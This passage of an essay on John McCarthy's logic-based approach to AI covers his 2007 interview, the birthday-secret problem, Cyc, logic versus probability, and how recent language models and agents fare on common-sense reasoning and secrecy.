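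McCarthy illustrated the idea of treating concepts as objects with a telephone number that Mike and Mary share. If Pat dials Mike's number, Pat has also dialled Mary's. But Pat may know Mike's number without knowing Mary's, and the usual rule that equals can replace equals would wrongly imply that Pat knows both. McCarthy proposed using separate terms for the number, which dialling involves, and the concept of the number, which knowing involves. "Mike's number" and "Mary's number" are different concepts of the same number, so the rule can be kept without implying that Pat knows Mary's number.

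### Programs that reason about themselves

McCarthy meant something practical by self-awareness. In a paper on robot consciousness, last revised in 2002, he wrote that a robot will often have to conclude that it cannot answer a question from memory and must look for outside information. This conclusion is hard to reach because failing to find an answer so far doesn't prove that memory doesn't contain one.

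A program can sometimes infer a fact about the world from its own lack of knowledge. One of McCarthy's examples from 1984 was "If I had an elder brother, I'd know it." Someone who knows of no elder brother can infer that they don't have one. *Notes on Self-Awareness* (McCarthy 2004) uses formulas to express a similar inference for a machine that knows it will be aware of its battery running low. If it has no such awareness, it can conclude that the battery is not low. A machine with a broken sensor should know that this inference is no longer safe. McCarthy thought that computers could be much more self-aware than humans, since a program can be given access to all of its own memory.

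He wanted programs to use the same ability to choose their methods. He preferred to keep full logic and have the program work out how to reason efficiently, whereas many researchers restricted logic to make computation faster. For example, a program might have to colour a map of the United States with four colours so that no neighbouring states match. California has only three neighbours, so there will always be a colour left for it and the program can leave it until last. Once California is set aside, Arizona has only three neighbours left, so the program can postpone it too. McCarthy reported that every state can be postponed in this way, and that the whole map can then be coloured without undoing any choice. He also wanted a theorem prover to detect that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas.

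He considered such heuristics the largest qualitative gap between human and computer performance, though the speed of computers often hid it. Ideally, he thought, a general reasoning program would take advice and run at perhaps a twentieth of the speed of a program built for the job. But he had made the least progress here, and in October 2006 he admitted that after all these years he still had no specific proposals.

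### Logic against probability

At AI@50 some speakers thought the field had already moved on from logic. The mathematician David Mumford argued that probabilistic methods had gradually displaced "brittle" logic over the previous fifty years. The language-processing specialist Eugene Charniak agreed: "Statistics has taken over natural language processing because it works." Peter Norvig of Google could point to a statistical system that translated between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, though nobody on its research staff spoke Arabic. But Ronald Brachman defended the 1955 idea that much of thought consists of manipulating words by rules.

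Mumford had gone further elsewhere, holding that probability describes thought itself better than logic does. In a blog discussion that February, david (2006) accepted that most effective algorithms came from probability and statistics, but noted that this could be "little evidence for the way humans think". McCarthy himself thought it clear that people do not use logic as their basic internal representation, and was interested in how one ought to reason.

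No answer he gave at the conference seems to survive, but he had answered the general objection in 1984. He wrote that probabilities would be fine "if we had the numbers", and that circumscription was for cases where we don't have them. He also argued that the proportion of birds that fly may be irrelevant to whether a particular bird can fly now. His main objection was that probability normally needs a sample space, meaning a list of all the possibilities made in advance. In the 2007 paper he repeated that probabilistic methods can remain confined to a situation whose limits a person has already set. He conceded that circumscription cannot weigh evidence and suits snap decisions.

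Probability handles the penguin example better than this reply suggests. The probability that Tweety flies may be 0.95 given that it is a bird and almost zero given that it is a penguin, so a new fact can overturn an expectation without any special mechanism. The objection about the sample space was stronger in 2006 than it is now, because a language model assigns probabilities to continuations of any text, including one about a bridge or a pair of oars that nobody listed beforehand. But these are probabilities of words, not events, and a model may assign a sentence a high probability without good evidence that it is true.

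### Language models and machine-checked proofs

In 2024 Alina Leidinger, Robert van Rooij and Ekaterina Shutova tested seven language models on general statements such as "Birds fly", the kind of example McCarthy used. The models often reacted sensibly to exceptions like penguins, but adding a supporting example, such as "Owls fly", or an irrelevant statement, such as "Lions have manes", could change whether they accepted the original statement.

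In 2025 James Ravi Kirkpatrick and Rachel Katharine Sterken ran a larger test, with 28 models and 20 patterns of reasoning from general statements that allow exceptions. Several of the leading models handled many of the problems well, but most models either had trouble telling a reasonable conclusion from a guaranteed one or read "birds fly" as "all birds fly". Asking models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy, by about 11 per cent on average among those that had scored above 75 per cent without it. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best systems of December 2026 can do.

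The tests bear most directly on nonmonotonic reasoning. Models now do much of it without being told what to minimise, which McCarthy's programs could not do. The common mistake, confusing what is reasonable with what is guaranteed, is serious by his standards because his argument from Gödel's theorem depends on that distinction. The tests also bear on elaboration tolerance. Anyone can add the oars to the puzzle in a sentence of English, without redesigning the model. But McCarthy also required that irrelevant additions not spoil the reasoning, and in the 2024 experiment the lions sometimes spoiled it.

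McCarthy also wanted programs that search well. The general theorem provers he knew were very slow, and the fast ones were narrow. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents directed by its staff did the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A system that can work through a proof of this size has closed much of the gap he complained about.

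It has done so in the part of reasoning that ordinary logic already covered. A proof checker accepts only guaranteed steps from fixed definitions, so it never has to decide whether a rock belongs to a mountain or whether someone forgot to mention a bridge. The language models guess which lemma to try and when to give up on it, and nobody has written down how to do this as general rules that a program could examine and revise. Neither the proof nor the two experiments tested contexts, concepts as objects or a machine's knowledge of its own state. McCarthy had allowed for this kind of success in 2004, when he wrote that a learning system might reach human-level performance without anyone understanding how to represent the information it uses. He wanted logic to provide that understanding.

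## The 2007 interview: common sense, learning and neural networks

On 12 September 2007, eight days after his eightieth birthday, McCarthy recorded an interview for the Computer History Museum in California. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford colleague who had worked on AI since the 1960s, asked the questions. The transcript preserves McCarthy's own words, which the notes from the previous summer often do not. It is the best record of how he defended logic late in life and of what he thought about machine learning.

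### Why he held on to logic

Nilsson raised the common objection that humans aren't all that logical and that much of what they do isn't deduction. McCarthy agreed, but said that people recognise a correct logical argument when they hear one, and that others can persuade them that their own arguments are incomplete or wrong. He added that humans developed logic to communicate with each other, long before there were computers. In a note to his 2004 slides, he had similarly written that psychologists had found many ways people reason illogically, but that these people will often accept correction.

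This is good evidence that people use logic to check conclusions, but weaker evidence about how a machine should reach them. A mind that formed its beliefs some other way could still accept a logical correction.

Towards the end of the interview, McCarthy asked Nilsson to "stuff in" the stronger claim that logic is as "inevitable" for AI as calculus is for physical systems. The comparison is good, but it supports less than he needed, because a planet follows its orbit without doing the calculus that physicists need to describe it. In *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (2017), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, separates three claims that someone might make for a logical theory of common sense. The strongest is that a program can store the theory's sentences and reason by proving things from them. A weaker claim is that the program uses the same concepts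 but reasons with them in some other way. The weakest is that the theory correctly describes what the program knows, however the program works internally. Davis illustrates the weakest claim with a program that solves differential equations numerically, although it contains none of the axioms that justify its method.

McCarthy's comparison with calculus supports the weakest claim. Logical AI, as he had pursued it since 1958, depended on the strongest.

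McCarthy also answered people who dismissed logic because it hadn't produced human-level AI. Every now and then, he said, somebody makes this argument in favor of their own idea and gets some money, and then their idea doesn't produce it "right away, either". His example was connectionism, the study of neural networks. This was a fair reply in 2007, because neither approach had produced human-level AI, so that failure couldn't show which was right. The reply is much weaker now that neural networks have succeeded at so many tasks. But their history supports the more modest claim that decades of disappointment are weak evidence about what an approach will eventually achieve.

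### Twenty areas and a birthday present

When Nilsson asked what a new graduate student should work on, McCarthy recommended representing particular areas of common-sense knowledge, which he thought was more important for the moment than new general theories. Nilsson asked how many areas it would take, perhaps six or a hundred, and McCarthy answered "20". He thought even ten might be enough for somebody to notice that "there really aren't ten, there are only three", and to put them together.

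His example was a problem Davis devised in 2001. In the version on Commonsense Reasoning's *Problem Page*, Alice and Bob want to surprise their sister Carol with a joint birthday present in two weeks. They go into a closed room to choose it and plan how to buy it. A program should be able to work out that the plan makes sense, and what happens when the story changes.

| Change to the story | Does the plan work? | What the program needs to know |
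|---|---|---|
| Carol is in the room too | No | People hear what others say near them |
| The door is open and Carol is in the next room | No | Sound travels through open doors |
| Alice and Bob talk on a walk outside instead | Yes | A closed room is only one way to keep Carol from hearing |
| Carol sees the present in the shop | Probably | Seeing a thing doesn't reveal who will get it |
| Carol sees that Alice and Bob have the present | Probably not | Carol can draw her own conclusions |
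| Alice and Bob wait until after the birthday | No | They also have to give her the present on time |

The goal of keeping the secret is easy to write in logic. If *p* is the statement "Alice and Bob are going to give Carol a bicycle", a first attempt might be:

∀t (t < birthday → ¬Knows(Carol, p, t))

The formula means that Carol does not know *p* at any time before her birthday. The secret is a fact about the bicycle, so the formula correctly allows Carol to see the bicycle in a shop. But it doesn't help the program keep the secret. For that, the program needs rules about how people learn things by hearing, seeing, reading a message or working something out. It must also be able to reason backwards. If Carol isn't surprised, it should infer that she found out. If Alice and Bob carried out the plan and Alice spent nothing, it should infer that Bob bought the present and Alice owes him her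 share.

Davis ruled out two shortcuts. One is to assume that nothing happens except the events in the story, which would imply that Alice and Bob do nothing else for two weeks. The other is to assume that Carol knows as little as possible, which would imply that she knows nothing at all. Circumscription could easily lead to either mistake if someone used it to minimise the wrong thing.

McCarthy said that anyone solving this problem ought to develop a general notion of keeping something secret. Rules such as not talking about the present in front of Carol, or not leaving it lying around, would then be special cases, and the same notion should work for a password. He wasn't sure whether anyone had published an attempt. Davis (2004) had already built part of what was needed in *Knowledge and Communication*, which gave a theory in first-order logic where a speaker can tell a hearer about events,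 other conversations and what anyone knows, including third parties. He proved that the theory is consistent, which was worth doing because statements about statements can easily produce paradoxes.

The larger programme went slowly, and ten years after the interview researchers still did not have twenty finished areas in which to look for the three. In his 2017 survey, Davis judged that time was the only area of common sense whose representation was nearly solved. Researchers had done considerable work on space, physics and everyday psychology, but much remained unknown, and they knew little about how to represent common-sense biology or social institutions.

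### Dinner with Cyc

Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to write common sense down by hand, and McCarthy had asked people to try things on it for him. "It's never really worked out", he said. Once, when the task was to arrange a dinner, Cyc had the information that a dinner requires a table and silverware, but it didn't infer that one table is enough and that each diner needs silverware.

Logic can easily express the difference between one table that all the diners share and a separate set of silverware for each diner, so the failure doesn't show that Cyc's language was too weak. Either nobody had entered the right facts about what a dinner requires, or the program didn't use them properly. McCarthy suspected that the problem was how Cyc handled the requirements for an action, but he added that the test was old and Cyc might have improved.

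McCarthy still thought Cyc was worthwhile and said that Douglas Lenat, who led it, had "made a real good try". He also wanted other projects with a quite different point of view, though he wasn't sure what it should be. When Nilsson suggested that someone go through Cyc's inadequacies one at a time, McCarthy thought it a good idea "provided you don't mean John McCarthy". He worried that a student who tried it could spend all his time on Cyc's politics and system administration. Two months later, McCarthy (2007) called Cyc's collection of facts "large but spotty" in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers.

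### Discrimination and description

When Nilsson asked about machine learning, McCarthy admitted that he didn't know much about the techniques. But he had looked at what the programs learned, and said it was mainly discrimination, meaning how to sort things into categories. He thought this very limited, and made his most testable claim: that "no learning program would, from experience, learn about secrecy".

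The distinction went back to his early work on computer vision at Stanford. Programs of the time could tell letters of the alphabet apart by checking, for example, whether a letter had a hole in it. McCarthy wanted a robot to pick things up. A label for the whole picture was no use for that, because the robot had to locate an object and represent its shape.

He conceded that a program might learn a formula giving the probability that something was secret. Such a program might correctly flag a document marked "confidential". But the formula would not cover who must not see the document, when the secrecy ends, or the fact that reading it aloud on a train would reveal its contents, all of which a description of secrecy would have to include.

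McCarthy had built a puzzle to show what he wanted learning programs to do. In *The elephant in the dark*, the journalist Wendy Grossman (2006) dated the puzzle to 1999 and reported on a talk he gave about it in London on 31 August 2006. The player sees a row of coloured squares in 13 positions, can click arrows that change the colours, and has to work out what lies behind them.

The answer McCarthy gives in *Challenges to Machine Learning* is a stack of four coloured bodies. A blue body six squares long lies above an orange one eight squares long, with two more underneath. At each position the player sees only the highest body. A click moves that body one step and leaves the others where they are. Suppose the blue body covers three squares at one end of the orange one, so that five orange squares are visible. If the blue body moves one step away, a sixth appears. A program that only classifies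 patterns of colour has no basis for inferring that the sixth square was already there.

McCarthy pointed out that calculating appearance from reality is much easier than calculating reality from appearance, because several realities can look the same. He disagreed with researchers who wanted a program to solve the puzzle from scratch. He thought programmers should give computers concepts such as "solid body" and "behind", which evolution had probably given babies. Stephen Muggleton and Ramon Otero had tried to solve the puzzle with inductive logic programming, in which a program learns general rules written in logic, but in 2007 McCarthy said they hadn't fully solved it.

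Today's AI agents, which can write programs and run experiments, would probably find it easy, since it only requires finding a few lengths, colours and positions. They would start with the concepts of a body and of one thing being behind another, as he recommended, but they learned these concepts from text and other data, without anyone having to formalise them first.

### Go and science from the Internet

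In a short 2005 manifesto on the future of AI, McCarthy wrote that AI still could not play go at master level or learn science from the Internet. AI systems can now do both, though neither ability came about in the way he expected.

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* McCarthy explained that human go players divide the board into smaller positions, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. He thought go programs played badly because they couldn't do this, which he called a "scandalous weakness". In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Nobody had programmed it to divide up the board. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated from the whole board who would win, and a search used both to look ahead. AlphaGo had learned from human games and from playing itself. A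 version called AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned only from playing itself and won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

So nobody had to fix the weakness McCarthy identified before a machine could beat a champion, but it may still have been a real weakness. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described training an opponent to exploit KataGo, a very strong program built on similar principles. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of the games, mostly by getting KataGo to misjudge a large ring of stones. Good human players can see that such a group is in danger.

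Learning science from the Internet is harder to test, but *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each typically taking a world expert about a day or less. The language model GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search and other tools, got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars a problem. Without Internet access it still got 46 right. Many of the problems depend on formulas from research papers, so Chandra and colleagues concluded that the leading models have effectively memorised large parts of the literature. In November 2007 McCarthy wrote that programs didn't understand language well enough to learn much by reading, which is no longer true.

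He had a more demanding standard for science as well. In his talk on the appearance puzzle, he used John Dalton's atomic theory as an example of finding the reality behind appearances. Dalton had to propose objects that nobody could see to explain the proportions in which substances combine, and McCarthy thought getting a program to do this was probably still too hard. The 50 physics problems require applying known techniques to new cases, so they don't test this ability. Physicists also have to construct theories and decide which questions to ask. According to Chandra and colleagues, AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, but had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

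### Can a learning program keep a secret?

Any leading language model can explain why Carol shouldn't be in the room and suggest a walk outside instead. That reasonably counts as description, and nobody wrote the rules of secrecy into the model. If learning from text counts as experience, McCarthy's claim was wrong.

McCarthy might have answered that the text language models learn from came from people who already understood secrets. A better test, then, is whether a program can learn about secrecy from the results of its own actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) provides some evidence. The work used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and gets rewards for good results, to teach a small language model when it is appropriate to share information. The trained model leaked substantially less in stories where one person confides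 in another and a third wants to know. It also agreed more closely with people about how sensitive different kinds of information are, with the correlation rising from 0.58 to 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On whether particular uses of information were acceptable, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.69, but it stayed at 0.48 when longer stories presented those cases. The model had learned something about secrecy from its rewards, but it already knew a great deal from text, and what it learned didn't carry over everywhere.

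Keeping a secret also requires keeping track of what other people know. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story in which a character wrongly believes that an object is still in a blue container, and the task was to predict where the character would look. GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100 per cent, whether or not the story revealed where the object really was. The older GPT-4o gave it 43 per cent in one condition and about 77 per cent in others. Human adults did worse than GPT-5 in one respect, because they rated the character 11 percentage points more likely to look in the object's true location when they knew that location themselves.

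The human results date from 2007, so GPT-5's training data could have included descriptions of the experiment. That matters because earlier models have failed when such stories were changed in small ways that make no difference to a human. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* avoids the problem by making models act on what others know. In this 2026 test, a correct answer earns the team a point, and telling another player something subtracts half a point. Informing a teammate therefore helps only if the teammate doesn't already know the answer. The models showed selective deficits in representing their own mental states, including what they did or didn't know.

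McCarthy expected the concept of secrecy to be the difficult part for AI, but for current models, acting on the concept consistently seems harder than understanding it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) scored 15 AI agents that operate computers on whether they finished a task and, separately, on whether they leaked information along the way. An agent could get full marks for the task and still leak information.

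### Scale or new ideas

In 2004, McCarthy rejected bigger neural networks and added, "Most likely we need fundamental new ideas." In 2007, he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

The success of scaling since then can be read as refuting McCarthy. Today's leading systems are still neural networks, which researchers have improved year after year with more data and computing power. Even the ability to follow what others know seems to grow this way. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that a study of 41 openly available models by Trott and colleagues found larger models more sensitive to what the people in a story knew. No one has come close to producing such abilities on a computer from the 1970s.

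The other reading is that the new ideas did arrive, as new ways to design and train networks. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a design that lets a network relate each word directly to the others in a passage. Others found that training a network to predict text gives it abilities it wasn't specifically trained for, and then used reinforcement learning to make it follow instructions and reason through problems. On this view McCarthy was right that bigger versions of the networks he knew would not be enough.

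In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, but that growth in computing power contributed even more to the overall improvement. So new ideas mattered a great deal, as McCarthy said they would, but he was wrong to think the field already had enough computing power. The new ideas were valuable largely because they let researchers use much more of it.

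In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* McCarthy wrote that both imitating humans and his own approach "should eventually succeed": "It is a race, but both racers seem to be walking." He never said that neural networks couldn't work. He objected more firmly that programs can learn only what their formalisms can represent, and that almost all learning systems could represent very little. Language models avoid much of this difficulty because they work with ordinary language, in which people can describe secrets, atoms and birthday presents.

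The birthday-present problem also fits McCarthy's 2004 concession that a learning system might succeed without giving understanding. A language model can answer Davis's questions, but its answers don't supply the general theory of secrecy that McCarthy asked for. Researchers now have to look for the representation after the model has learned it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* looks for how a model represents the difference between what is true and what somebody believes.
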